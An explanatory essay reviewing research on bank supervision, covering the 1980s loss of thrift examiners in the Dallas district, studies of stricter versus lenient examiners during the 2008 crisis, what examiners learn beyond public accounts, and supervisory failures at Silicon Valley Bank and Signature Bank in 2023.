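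Comparing Arkansas with Missouri is the most helpful for ruling out oil as an explanation. The two states border each other, and oil made up less than 2 percent of Arkansas's output on average and a similarly small share of Missouri's. Only Arkansas lost its supervisors, and its thrifts took on much more risk. The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only two states, but it is at least as large as the estimate for the whole district.

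The main result hardly changes without the federally chartered thrifts in Texas, which did not increase their risky investments significantly more than those in the rest of the district. Texas is a possible concern because its thrifts had a terrible reputation and, according to the FDIC, their assets grew by 117 percent between 1982 and 1985, twice the national rate.

A third possibility is that the district's thrifts gambled because they were already close to failure. The owners of a nearly insolvent thrift keep the gains if a risky investment pays off, while the deposit insurer covers most of the losses if it doesn't. If an unrelated shock to the district's thrifts had led them to gamble in this way, those with the least capital should have added the most risk. Kandrac and Schlusche found no significant difference between thrifts with more and less capital, but their estimates are too imprecise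 to rule out that a thrift with three points less capital added almost four points more in risky investments.

Weak capital probably did matter in another way. At the end of 1983, capital excluding goodwill and similar items was 0.4 percent of assets across the US thrift industry. This gave thrifts everywhere a motive to gamble, and the loss of supervisors gave those in this district the opportunity. An industry with more of its own money at stake might have reacted less to losing its supervisors.

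Kandrac and Schlusche also ran a placebo test, which looks for the same effect in a group that should not show it. Commercial banks in the five states could lend to the same developers but had different supervisors, who had not moved. The researchers matched each thrift with two commercial banks in the same district that were similar in size, capital, deposit funding and mortgage lending, and were in a metropolitan area if the thrift was, or outside one if it was not. Risky property investments at the district's commercial banks changed little compared with those at similar banks elsewhere, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that a general lending boom was not the explanation.

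The main remaining weakness is that the evidence comes from one event. All 167 thrifts lost their supervisors at once, so anything else that affected thrifts but not commercial banks in these five states in late 1983 would look like an effect of supervision. Still, it is hard to think of another event that would have affected thrifts in Arkansas but not in Missouri. Kandrac and Schlusche also treat each county as a separate case when they calculate margins of error, which probably makes their estimates look more precise than they are.

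### The emergency examinations of 1986

At the start of 1986, the Board's chairman summoned the presidents of the other eleven Home Loan Banks and asked for help. Ten agreed to lend staff, but San Francisco kept its people at home because California's thrifts were in trouble too. In all, 250 supervisors and examiners came to the district for six weeks, or about three weeks of one person's time per thrift.

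Many of the thrifts had gone two or three years without a full examination. Examinations in the district more than tripled from 1985, and enforcement actions rose by 76 percent. Staff also tried to replace managers, asked for some thrifts to be closed and sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice.

The gap in risky investments stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived, and it narrowed in later years. The delay is unsurprising, since a thrift can stop making development loans much faster than it can get rid of existing ones.

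This is weaker evidence than the original rise. The south-western economy was deteriorating by then, and thrifts might have cut back on new property lending anyway. But the timing fits, and the number of enforcement actions suggests that the visiting staff found many problems that the district's own staff had missed or lacked time to deal with.

### Fewer people and less experience

The district lost people and experience at the same time, so we can't tell from the rise in risk which loss did more damage. The emergency examinations provide a little evidence, because the borrowed staff knew nothing about the individual thrifts, yet risk stopped growing soon after they came. Many people with general training can apparently do a lot of good without local knowledge.

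Local knowledge probably still helps supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche suggest that the gap narrowed after 1986 partly because the district's new supervisors were getting to know their thrifts. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that banks took more risk after a regulator closed the field offices that had supervised them.

Examiner headcount can be misleading. In the 1984 fiscal year, 43 percent of the district's examiners were trainees, compared with 22 percent nationally and 27 percent in the Atlanta district. Trainees also take up experienced colleagues' time, and the Board was short of experienced examiners who could teach them.

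Hiring was slow for other reasons too. At the end of 1983, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending for the president, ordered staff cuts, so the district needed an exemption before it could recruit more examiners. Pay was also low. The Board's average examiner earned $24,775 in 1984, compared with $30,764 at the OCC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve, and thrifts regularly hired away experienced examiners. In 1985 the Board moved its examiners to the regional Home Loan Banks to escape federal limits on pay and staffing. The number of examinations in the district did not return to its earlier level until 1986.

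The supervisors' legal powers stayed the same throughout, but the district lost the people who knew how to use them within a few months and took more than two years to replace them.

Bank Director's *When All The Examiners Left* (2020) quotes Kandrac and Schlusche's argument that modern supervisors should matter too, since supervision mattered even when a notoriously ineffective agency did it. They seem right that modern supervision has an effect, but their argument doesn't show how large the effect is at an agency that is already reasonably well staffed. Adding 18 field agents to an agency with two would probably change much more than adding 18 to an agency with 200.

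### Failures and their cost

Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision led to about 24 more failures and cost the insurance fund $5.4 billion, or over $10 billion in 2018 dollars. Bank Director gives the same figures in its article on the final version of the study.

They estimated this number rather than counting failures in the district. They first used thrifts in other districts to estimate how much risky property investments and dubious capital raised the odds of failure between 1983 and 1990. They then applied those estimates to the additional risk in the Dallas district and found that it raised the odds of failure there by 30 percent. About 26 percent of thrifts outside the district failed, so 30 percent higher odds means a failure rate of about 31 percent. Finally, they multiplied the additional failures by the average cost of a failure in the district.

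Kandrac and Schlusche call their calculation naive. Five percent of 167 thrifts is only eight or nine, so they seem to have reached 24 by assuming that the district's state-chartered thrifts, which were not part of the main comparison, reacted in the same way. For the federally chartered thrifts alone, the cost would be about $2 billion. But the calculation leaves out any additional losses at thrifts that would have failed anyway.

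Those losses may have been large. Between 1983 and 1990, failures in the Dallas district cost the insurance fund 81 percent of the failed thrifts' assets. The next most expensive district was Topeka, at 36 percent. After controlling for the local economy and the thrifts' condition a year before failure, Kandrac and Schlusche still find that failures in the Dallas district cost about 30 percentage points more. They give two reasons:

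- **Late closure.** The odds that a failed thrift had already been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier were two to three times as high in the Dallas district.
- **Worse assets.** The companies that took over failed thrifts accepted a smaller share of their assets, by 9 to 12 percentage points, and left more bad loans with the insurance fund.

Commercial bank failures in the district did not clearly cost more than those elsewhere. The high cost of thrift failures was not limited to Texas, since Arkansas had the most expensive thrift failures of any state when weighted by size. But this evidence is weaker than the evidence on risk-taking because it compares districts only after the move, so it cannot show whether thrift failures in these five states would have been unusually expensive without the move.

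Better staffing in one district would not have prevented the savings and loan crisis. The crisis cost about $160 billion, and even the $5.4 billion estimate is about 3 percent of that. The FDIC blames the crisis on many mistakes, including deregulation without stronger supervision, lax capital rules and an insurance fund with too little money to close insolvent thrifts.

But paying the staff to move to Dallas would have been a bargain. Giving each of the 37 people who resigned $100,000, about four times the average thrift examiner's salary in 1984, would have cost $3.7 million.

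## Banks examined by stricter or better-informed examiners

The thrifts in the Dallas district lost most of their supervisors and most of their supervisors' experience at the same time. To test whether it matters who examines a bank, researchers need to compare similar banks that get about the same amount of supervision from different people. A scheduling rule for small US banks makes that comparison possible.

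### Federal and state examiners take turns

A US bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking agency and either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. To spare healthy banks from double visits, the federal agencies accept the state's examination in place of every second one of their own. Federal and state teams can therefore take turns examining a typical state-chartered bank with good ratings and less than $10 billion in assets, with 12 or 18 months between examinations. Both teams use the same CAMELS scale.

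*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the ratings that the two kinds of examiner gave the same bank. Federal examiners were systematically stricter. The average gap was small, about a tenth of a grade at most, judging by how Correia and colleagues compare it with their own results.

State examiners may be just as able. Tomy, of the University of Chicago's business school, suggests that they care more about the local economy and hesitate to give a rating that could reduce credit and jobs in their state. Correia and colleagues define a stricter examiner as one who gives a worse rating to a bank with the same current and expected performance. The rotation therefore provides evidence mainly about the effect of strictness and little about the effect of skill.

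### Whose turn it was when Lehman Brothers failed

The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and hundreds of ordinary banks failed in the following years. Correia and colleagues realised that the rotation had, more or less by chance, given some banks a stricter examiner at the start of the crisis.

Two hypothetical banks are examined every 18 months, most recently in March 2008. A state team examined the first bank, so a federal team is due in September 2009. A federal team examined the second, so a state team is due in September 2009, and federal examiners will not lead another examination there until March 2011, after the wave of bank failures has peaked.

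The study covers about 3,600 state-chartered banks. It counts a bank as strictly supervised if federal examiners led at least one examination there in the 18 months after Lehman failed. Federal examiners also step in when a bank gets into trouble. They lead almost nine in ten examinations in the last year before a failure, compared with six in ten at all banks. Correia and colleagues therefore used only the part of the difference in supervision that the rotation between state and federal examiners predicts. If a bank's last four examinations had alternated and the state had led the latest one, federal examiners were due next.

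The two groups looked alike before the crisis. Correia and colleagues found that at the end of 2007, banks due for a federal examination and banks due for a state one had the same average rating, 1.58. Bad loans were 1.2 percent of all loans in both groups, and equity was about 11 percent of assets.

One examination could affect a bank for five years because a bank rated 3 or worse usually drops out of the rotation and gets more frequent examinations, and supervisors were short of staff. As failures mounted, they concentrated on the banks they already knew to be in trouble. A bank with equally bad loans but a milder first examiner was a lower priority. The gap in ratings narrowed in early 2010, when federal examiners were due at more of the other banks, but did not disappear until 2014.

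If this explanation is right, the staff shortage made differences between examiners matter more. With more people, the agencies could have sent a second examiner sooner to correct the first one's leniency.

### What the stricter examiners changed

The detailed figures date from October 2025. Correia and colleagues revised the study in July 2026 and reached the same conclusions.

| Outcome between late 2008 and the end of 2013 | Average | Effect of a strict examination early in the crisis |
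|---|---|---|
| CAMELS rating (higher is worse) | 2.05 | +0.22 |
| Chance of a rating of 3 or worse | 21% | +9.5 points |
| New provisions for loan losses, share of loans | 0.91% | +0.24 points |
| Reported equity, share of assets | 9.1% | −0.31 points |
| Chance of a public enforcement action | 18% | +5.7 points |
| Chance of paying no dividends at all | 11% | +3.2 points |
| Chance of failure | 3.4% | +3.2 points |
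| Growth in total loans | 14% | −5.8 points |

All of these effects are statistically significant at the 1 percent level.

The stricter examiners made banks admit losses. A bank decides how much money to set aside for loans that may go bad, but an examiner who disagrees can make it correct financial reports it has already filed. Correia and colleagues found that these corrections become much more common in the month of an examination and just after it, particularly when federal examiners lead. Failing banks examined in their last year lower their reported equity about 30 percent of the time afterward and almost never raise it. In the five years before a bank fails, its equity typically falls by about 9 percent of assets, and around 4 percentage points of that fall appear only after corrections.

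The strictly supervised banks paid out less of their earnings to shareholders, yet they reported less equity. Correia and colleagues reasonably conclude that the other banks had overstated their equity. A strict examiner could therefore make a bank safer and still leave it looking weaker on paper, because the bank reported its equity more honestly.

The size of the cut in dividends is doubtful. Correia and colleagues estimate the cut at 1.4 percent of a bank's assets over the whole period. But in their data the average bank paid out 11 percent of its assets in little more than five years, which is implausible for banks that earned about 1 percent of assets in 2007. The direction of the effect is easier to believe, because more banks stopped paying dividends.

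Strictly supervised banks also spent roughly a fifth more time under examination. They had about 0.5 more examinations than the average of 4.6, and each one lasted about four days longer than the average of 49. The extra time resulted from their worse ratings, so it is a consequence of strictness, but it may account for some of the later effects. Hirtle and colleagues linked a 20 percent increase in examiner hours to noticeably steadier earnings.

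### Why stricter examiners closed more banks

Thrifts that lost their supervisors in the 1980s became more likely to fail, but so did banks with stricter supervisors in 2008. Both results can be true because supervisors do different things before and after a bank makes bad loans.

The Dallas district lost its supervisors while thrifts were still deciding which loans to make, whereas by the end of 2008 banks had already made the property loans that would ruin some of them. Even a strict examiner could not undo those loans, but could make a bank recognise its losses and help to close it, while a lenient examiner could let it keep operating.

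Supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank, and the FDIC prefers to do it on a Friday. Of the 557 commercial banks that failed between 2000 and 2023, all but 28 failed on a Friday. Between 1865 and 1935, mostly before federal deposit insurance existed, owners and frightened depositors usually determined the timing, so failures happened about equally often on every working day. Insured depositors have little reason to run, so an insolvent bank may stay open until a supervisor acts.

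Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) concluded from historical evidence in *Bank Failures* that banks almost always fail because of poor underlying finances, whether or not depositors ran. But some banks are neither clearly sound nor clearly insolvent, and whether supervisors close them depends on how an examiner values their loans.

The examiner's judgement also determines which legal powers a supervisor can use. A 1991 law provides for drastic restrictions, called prompt corrective action, on banks whose capital falls below set levels. Only about a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced these restrictions before failing. One reason is that a bank's reported equity often falls to the lowest legal category only just before the bank fails. If examiners make a bank report its losses earlier, its capital falls below the legal threshold earlier, and supervisors can act while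 some of the bank's value can still be saved.

If half of the banks in the sample had a strict examiner early in the crisis, an average failure rate of 3.4 percent and a gap of 3.2 points imply that 5.0 percent of strictly supervised banks failed, compared with 1.8 percent of the others. Correia and colleagues say the effect came mainly from banks more exposed to the fall in house prices, where it was 4.3 points, compared with 2.1 points at less exposed banks. But failures were much rarer at the less exposed banks, so strictness raised their chance of failure proportionally more. The difference between the two estimates could also easily be due to chance.

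### Cheaper failures, but more of them

When a bank fails, the FDIC's insurance fund usually pays another bank to take over the deposits, and the fund bears the loss on the assets. In this sample, the loss averaged 22 percent of the failed bank's assets, and it was 9 percentage points lower at strictly supervised banks. For a failed bank with $200 million in assets, the average loss would be $44 million, and a 9-point reduction would save $18 million.

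The estimate is imprecise because it comes from only 116 failures. It is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the data are compatible with anything from no saving to about 19 points. A simpler comparison that ignores the rotation gives a saving of 5 points. The evidence that strict examiners raised the number of failures is much stronger.

Among banks that failed, those under strict supervision failed 432 days sooner, on average. That left nearly insolvent banks less time to gamble on risky loans. Correia and colleagues estimate that earlier failure accounts for at most a third of the saving. Early closure also has a drawback, because the FDIC must then sell the bank when buyers are scarce. Failed banks attracted two to three times as many bids in 2012–14 as in 2009–11.

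The rest of the saving may come from retained dividends and from more accurate accounts, which help buyers know what they are bidding for. Strict examiners probably also closed some banks that were healthier than the ones lenient examiners closed, which would lower the average loss even if strictness saved no money at any individual bank.

If half of the banks had a strict examiner, as in the earlier example, the estimates imply that failures cost about 20 percent of assets at strictly supervised banks and 29 percent at the others. These figures are per failure, so they don't show that strict supervision lowered the total cost.

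| | Share of banks failing | Loss when a bank fails | Loss per $100 of assets at all banks in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict examiner | 5.0% | 20% | $1.00 |
| Lenient examiner | 1.8% | 29% | $0.52 |

This calculation assumes that failed banks were as large as the rest of their group. It implies that the insurance fund lost about twice as much through 2013 where examiners were strict. Strictness would have saved the fund money overall only if the banks that lenient examiners left open had caused large losses afterwards, and Correia and colleagues do not estimate those later losses. Some of those banks may have recovered, while others may have survived by lending to the wrong people, which would have hurt the economy without adding to the fund's losses.

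Correia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether supervisors close too many banks or too few. Tomy adds that their results show the effect of stricter supervision compared with milder supervision, not compared with none.

### The cost in lost lending

Banks that had a strict examiner early in the crisis lent less. The average bank's loans grew by 14 percent between mid-2008 and the end of 2013, and having a strict examiner reduced that growth by 5.8 percentage points. Banks with strict examiners also ended up with about 3 percent fewer branches and 2 percent fewer employees than they would otherwise have had.

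Some of this lending was probably not worth having. A bank can hide a loss by lending a failing borrower the money to keep up payments, a practice called evergreening, and a strict examiner stops this. But Correia and colleagues found that business loans fell about as much as property loans, although businesses defaulted less often in the crisis. This suggests that sound borrowers lost credit too. A bank that admits losses has less equity, so it can lend less before it reaches the legal minimum.

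By the end of 2018, the gap in lending had shrunk to half a point and was no longer statistically significant. The margin of error is about six points either way, so a lasting shortfall is still possible. The study also follows individual banks that stayed open, so it cannot show how many borrowers went without credit and how many found another lender.

In a November 2026 post on Liberty Street Economics, the researchers describe a trade-off in which stricter supervision makes bank failures less costly but can reduce lending. The trade-off is probably worst in a crisis, when banks have little spare capital and other lenders are also cutting back.

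Outside a crisis, stricter supervision may even increase lending. In 2011, the federal government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision, the successor to the Home Loan Bank Board, and moved its thrifts to stricter supervisors. *The Death of a Regulator* (Granja and Leuz, 2024) studies the effects of this change. According to a summary by Correia and colleagues, the paper found that stricter supervision can push banks to fix poor management and lending practices, and that lending then rises.

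This conflicts with how Correia and colleagues see the examiner's job. They compare examiners to health inspectors, who can close a dirty restaurant but can't rescue a failing business model. The comparison fits a nearly insolvent bank, but it is less apt for a badly run bank that has capital, as some of the thrifts that Granja and Leuz studied seem to have been.

Other studies suggest that supervision changes who gets loans. *Banking Supervision, Monetary Policy and Risk-Taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2020) used loan records from several European countries and found that supervision reduced credit to risky firms and increased it to firms that were up to date on their payments. However, *Bank Supervision and Corporate Credit Supply* (Ivanov and Wang, 2024) found that US banks cut their credit commitments after a downgrade. A fall in total lending is therefore a poor measure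 of the harm from stricter supervision unless researchers also know which borrowers lost credit.

### What examiners know that financial reports don't show

A better-informed examiner knows something about the bank that outsiders don't, while a strict one might just be harder to satisfy. If examiners only repeated what was already in the public accounts, a government could replace many of them with software that analyzes those accounts.

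Correia and colleagues tested how well ratings predict failure, compared with a few figures from banks' financial reports, such as earnings, equity, reliance on expensive funding and loan growth. They scored each method by how often it would rank a bank that later failed as riskier than one that did not. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Prediction based on | Failure within a year | Failure four to five years ahead |
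|---|---|---|
| CAMELS ratings | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Financial reports | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.96 | 0.79 |

These scores are for banks that the researchers had not used to build the prediction.

Ratings predict bank failure very well in the final year but poorly several years ahead, when there would be more time to change course. Loan growth alone is a better predictor at the longer horizon. Tomy considers one-year prediction a low bar, since simple accounting formulas have long predicted corporate bankruptcy about as well. Examiners may also wait to give a 5 until the bank's failure is obvious. And because supervisors decide when to close a bank, a rating of 5 partly predicts their own decision.

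The comparison somewhat understates the value of examinations, though. Financial reports predict failure as well as they do partly because examiners have made banks correct them.

In *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Beyhaghi, Chae and two colleagues (2026) tried to measure directly what examiners add. All four work in the Federal Reserve System, and they used its confidential ratings from 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. These ratings also run from 1 to 5, but they cover the whole company and give weight to risk management.

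They first predicted each rating from the company's previous rating, its finances and market data. These predictions explained 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. They attributed the rest to the examiner. If the predicted rating is 2.2 and the examiner gives a 3, the examiner's contribution is 0.8 grades.

The model explains 70 to 80 percent of what examiners do, but that share can't be credited to public information alone, because the model also uses the previous rating, which is confidential and reflects whatever earlier examiners found out. If an examiner discovered weak risk management in 2010 and it was still weak in 2011, the model can largely predict the 2011 rating. The unexplained 20 to 30 percent is therefore closer to what examiners learned that year than to everything they know and the public doesn't.

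It is also an impure measure of news because, as Tomy points out, it includes anything relevant that the model leaves out, as well as random noise and errors in the data. Two examiners with the same information can also weigh it differently.

To separate information from noise, Beyhaghi and colleagues checked whether examiners depart further from the prediction when they have better access:

- **On site.** Examiners who visited the company departed from the prediction by 0.027 grades more than those who worked remotely. Almost all of the difference came from companies without publicly traded shares, about which outsiders know least.
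- **Close by.** Examiners based 50 miles or more from the company stayed 0.033 grades closer to the prediction than those who were nearer.

These effects are small. The average departure from the predicted grade was about 0.22 grades. On-site work increased that departure by 12 percent, and being close by increased it by about 15 percent. The on-site increase, 0.027 grades, is equivalent to moving one company in 37 by a full grade.

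The pattern is consistent with examiners learning things in person that they can't learn from a screen. The distance effect also held when the researchers compared different examiners at the same company. But a larger departure could equally mean that face-to-face contact makes examiners more arbitrary, for instance because they like or dislike the managers. Tomy also warns that the method can produce bias when size and access are correlated, since companies with publicly traded shares tend to be large.

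### Differences between examiners, and between years

Some examiners are consistently tougher than others. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that when an examiner's measured toughness is one grade higher, ratings at the other banks they examine are about a quarter of a grade tougher than predicted. Few examiners can be that extreme, but one whose measured toughness is a fifth of a grade higher would still shift ratings by about 0.05 grades, more than on-site work or distance did.

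A bank's rating depends partly on which examiner it happens to get, and Tomy notes that the supply of credit can then depend on the examiner instead of on the bank's condition. Training and second opinions might reduce such differences, but neither study can show how much discretion examiners should keep. Forcing every rating to match the model would remove the unfair differences, but it would also remove whatever examiners had learned in person.

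Strictness also changes over time. Beyhaghi and colleagues describe examiners as lenient in booms, when risks build up, and strict after crises, when borrowers most need credit. Their figures only partly support this. Examiners were strictest in 2014, at 0.08 grades tougher than the benchmark, and became more lenient before the bank failures of 2023. But they were most lenient during the 2008 crisis, at 0.28 grades easier than the benchmark.

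Leniency in the middle of a crisis has at least two possible explanations. Examiners may have deliberately held back from downgrading banks because they feared making the credit shortage worse. Or banks' finances may have deteriorated so fast that the model's predictions changed before examiners could finish their work, which would be another symptom of too few staff. Either way, the same number of examiners can be more or less strict at different times.

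Banks respond to these judgements. After a rating one grade tougher than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9 percent lower, its lending fell by 2.1 percentage points, and its capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points. Ratings differed from predictions by only about 0.22 grades on average, so a typical tougher-than-predicted rating would shrink assets by about 1.3 percent. The strict examinations of 2008 and 2009 also worsened ratings by 0.22 grades on average, but they reduced loan growth by far more, probably largely because they came at the start of a crisis and brought years of extra scrutiny.

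Banks that received unexpectedly lenient ratings later had a share of bad loans about 0.1 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 1.3 percent. This suggests that some examiners were wrong, or that banks took advantage of their leniency. If examiners had departed from the model mostly because they had better information, the banks they rated leniently should have ended up with fewer bad loans.

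### Inspections and closed field offices

Two European studies suggest that examiners can influence banks through inspections as well as ratings. In Italy, Passalacqua and colleagues (2021) found that banks became more likely to reclassify loans as bad after an unexpected examination. Because the examinations were unexpected, it is less likely that banks had already planned to clean up their accounts at the time of a scheduled visit. In Portugal, Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues (2023), in *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, found that on-site inspections made banks less likely to refinance "zombie" firms, which survive only because their lenders keep them going. Both results fit the US evidence.

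Distance seems to affect banks' behaviour more than the small effect on ratings would suggest. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela studied closed field offices of the OCC, which runs its daily supervision of national banks from more than 60 local offices. They used the agency's old internal telephone directories to track openings and closings from 1984 to 2014, as they describe in *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

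When banking activity declined near a large office, the OCC tended to merge smaller neighbouring offices into it. The banks those smaller offices supervised lost their local examiners because of a decline elsewhere. Gopalan and colleagues compared these banks with unaffected banks in the same metropolitan area, which faced the same local economy.

The affected banks' capital ratio fell by 3.7 percent relative to the others, so a bank with capital of 8 percent of assets would drop to about 7.7 percent. The ratio fell because the banks paid out more cash to shareholders, not because of loan losses. Their dividends rose by 10 percent more than at unaffected banks. Two to three years later, they also failed more often.

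The effect was stronger where the closure lengthened the drive between the bank and its examiners. This suggests that distance caused the effect, though merging offices may also replace examiners who knew a bank well with people who don't.

Local examiners could also become too friendly with the banks they see every week. The researchers conclude that the benefits of local supervision outweigh any such conflict of interest, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. But state examiners are also local, and they are more lenient. They answer to a state that wants its banks to keep lending, whereas the OCC's field staff work for a national agency. An agency can probably get the benefits of local supervision with less leniency if its local examiners answer to officials elsewhere.

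## Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank: problems that were seen and not corrected in time

Averages can show that stricter examiners change what banks do, but they don't show the steps between an examiner noticing a problem and a bank fixing it. We can trace those steps in two bank failures from March 2023, because the supervisors published much of what they knew and when they knew it. California closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) on Friday 10 March, and New York closed Signature Bank that Sunday. Each had over $100 billion in assets and its own team of examiners.

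The Federal Reserve was SVB's main federal supervisor, and the FDIC was Signature's. Both agencies published reviews of their own work on 28 April, seven weeks after SVB failed. Warning signs are easy to find once a bank has failed, and the review team acknowledged in the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) that it had the benefit of hindsight.

### Two bank runs

Both banks relied heavily on deposits above the $250,000 limit for federal insurance. Uninsured depositors can lose money if a bank fails, so they have good reason to withdraw early.

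SVB had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds when interest rates were low. The Federal Reserve raised rates sharply from March 2022, and SVB's bonds lost value, because a bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth less when new bonds pay 4 percent. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it was selling bonds and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after.

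Signature's customers, some of them cryptocurrency firms, began to run on the day SVB closed, asking to withdraw 20 percent of the bank's deposits. According to the FDIC (2023), Signature's managers struggled to work out how much they needed to borrow, asked one lender too late in the day, and had pledged too little collateral to borrow enough from the Federal Reserve. New York's Department of Financial Services, which examined Signature jointly with the FDIC, gave broadly the same account in its own review, according to bankregblog's *The NYSDFS Report on the Failure of Signature Bank*.

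### What SVB's examiners knew and when

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* describe a bank that tripled in size in two years while its supervisors treated it as a well-run regional bank. The Federal Reserve also reconstructed what its examiners did:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Federal Reserve raises the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion |
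| 2019–21 | SVB grows from $71 billion to $211 billion |
| February 2021 | SVB moves to large-bank supervision, and a new team starts to form |
| May 2021 | The outgoing team rates the bank 2 overall and 1 for liquidity, as in previous years |
| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity. It considers a poor rating for governance but postpones the decision |
| May 2022 | The team issues three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
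| August 2022 | Supervisors lower the overall rating to 3 but still rate liquidity satisfactory |
| November 2022 | The team issues a finding on SVB's interest-rate model and plans to lower its rating for market risk |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff brief the Federal Reserve's governors on rising rates, with SVB as an example |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB fails with 31 findings open |

Examiners had seen signs of the interest-rate problem much earlier. SVB estimated how much its economic value would fall if rates rose, and had set a limit on that loss. It exceeded the limit for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, examiners saw the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but gave only advice or verbal comments, which did not oblige the bank to act.

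Meanwhile, in April 2022, the bank changed its model to assume that depositors would keep their money there for longer. This lowered its measured risk, even though the bank hadn't sold any bonds. It also got rid of hedges that would have protected its income if rates rose. The new team discussed a full examination of interest-rate risk for 2022, but put it off until the third quarter of 2023 to make time for governance and liquidity.

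Other people at the Federal Reserve had noticed the problem. An internal report in June 2022 listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their capital. SVB was on the list, and every bank ranked above it was smaller. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* concluded that the agency had identified the relevant risks, but that it was unclear how these warnings had affected the supervision of SVB.

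### Signature's missing examiners

The FDIC struggled to keep its team at Signature fully staffed. The team had three authorised positions in 2017, five from 2018 to 2021 and seven in 2022. At least one position was vacant 60 percent of the time, and 17 people served on the team in just over six years, not counting examiners on short-term loan.

When the lead examiner's five-year term ended in 2021, the FDIC advertised the job twice and found nobody qualified. A supervisor did it alongside his own job for most of 2022. The shortage eased partly by luck, when another large bank switched to OCC supervision and its FDIC examiners became available.

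The shortage extended beyond one bank. The FDIC's New York region had 61 positions for examiners of large banks, and from 2020 an average of 40 percent of them, or about 24, were vacant or filled by temporary staff. For 2023, vacant or soon-to-be-vacant positions accounted for 30 percent of the hours that the region's 13 largest-bank teams were supposed to work.

FDIC officials blamed New York's cost of living and competition from private firms and other regulators that paid more. Examiners could also find easier jobs at the same grade elsewhere in the FDIC. A working group suggested higher pay or grades for lead examiners, and a 2022 agreement raised pay across the agency.

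The FDIC was often late in finishing its reviews of Signature Bank. Examiners were supposed to finish a review and discuss it with the bank within 50 to 60 days, then send a letter within another 45. Of the 36 reviews that led to a letter, 17 took at least 250 days from start to letter. The annual report for 2021 took 347 days, while the median for banks under the same kind of supervision was 167. The FDIC also cancelled or postponed about 30 percent of the reviews it had planned for 2017 to 2021, mostly because it lacked staff.

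Yet a researcher who counted examiner hours might have missed the shortage. From 2017 to 2022, the FDIC planned about 77,000 hours at Signature and worked slightly more. Temporary staff filled the gaps, but officials said an examiner needed at least six months to get to know a bank like Signature, and permanent staff had to spend time teaching newcomers.

The planned hours were probably too low as well. The FDIC based its 2017 plan on Signature having $35 billion in assets and its 2022 plan on $85 billion. If the hours needed grow with assets to the power of 0.6, as Eisenbach and colleagues estimate, Signature needed about 70 percent more hours, but the planned hours rose by only 27 percent. The $85 billion figure was also below the bank's actual size, which had already reached $118 billion by the end of 2021.

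### Staff, skills, delay and policy

The reviews offer at least four explanations, and they don't explain the same thing.

Understaffing is a plausible reason why supervisors noticed problems late. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3 percent. Examiner hours at SVB fell from 2017 to 2020 as the bank grew, then rose sharply after it moved to large-bank supervision. The new team found serious weaknesses within months, but at the end of 2022 it had only 15 full-time staff, although the San Francisco Fed had asked for 20.

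The new team was also better qualified. The earlier examiners came mostly from a pool that worked on small and regional banks. One person would review SVB's interest-rate risk and bond portfolio, and sometimes its liquidity too, in two or three weeks. When specialists examined liquidity in 2021, they found the bank fell short of guidance that applied to banks of every size, so the earlier team had missed failings under guidance it was already supposed to apply.

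Similarly, in 2022 the FDIC brought in experienced examiners to review Signature's corporate governance, and they found basic weaknesses that officials thought had probably been there for years. Both agencies added hours and expertise at about the same time, so we can't tell from these cases which helped more. But at Signature, examiners worked most of the planned hours, which suggests that skill and continuity were scarcer than examiners' time.

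Neither explanation accounts for what happened after the examiners found problems. SVB's new team considered rating its governance as poor in autumn 2021, but the team and its superiors decided they needed more evidence, because the old team had rated the bank satisfactory only months before. Supervisors downgraded the rating the following August. The downgrade created a presumption that they would take at least informal enforcement action, so they began to draft an agreement with the bank, but they still hadn't finalized it seven months later.

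The delay at Signature was stranger. Examiners discussed the governance review with the bank's managers in May 2022, but the FDIC held back its critical letter about the review until it had issued the overdue annual report for 2021. In that report, which came out in December, the FDIC described the board and management as satisfactory. It sent the letter on 23 January 2023. Signature had until 9 March to respond, asked for more time, and failed three days after the deadline.

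The Federal Reserve also blamed policies set by its own leaders. Raising the threshold for tougher supervision in 2018 delayed that supervision for SVB by at least three years, and supervisors worried about seeming to apply large-bank standards early. Staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. In 2021, supervisors told SVB to expect an enforcement agreement on information technology, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it.

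The change of threshold is well documented, but the effect of the pressure is harder to judge. No formal policy required staff to collect more evidence, and people interviewed after a failure have reason to blame their superiors. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog says the review's most interesting conclusions are also its most nebulous. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* argues that inflation and the Federal Reserve's own rate rises deserve the blame that the review puts on the 2018 reforms.

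The FDIC was about as slow with Signature as the Federal Reserve was with SVB, and it attributed its slowness to staff shortages and decisions by its New York managers. Pressure from the top probably made things worse at SVB, but an agency can apparently be this slow without such pressure.

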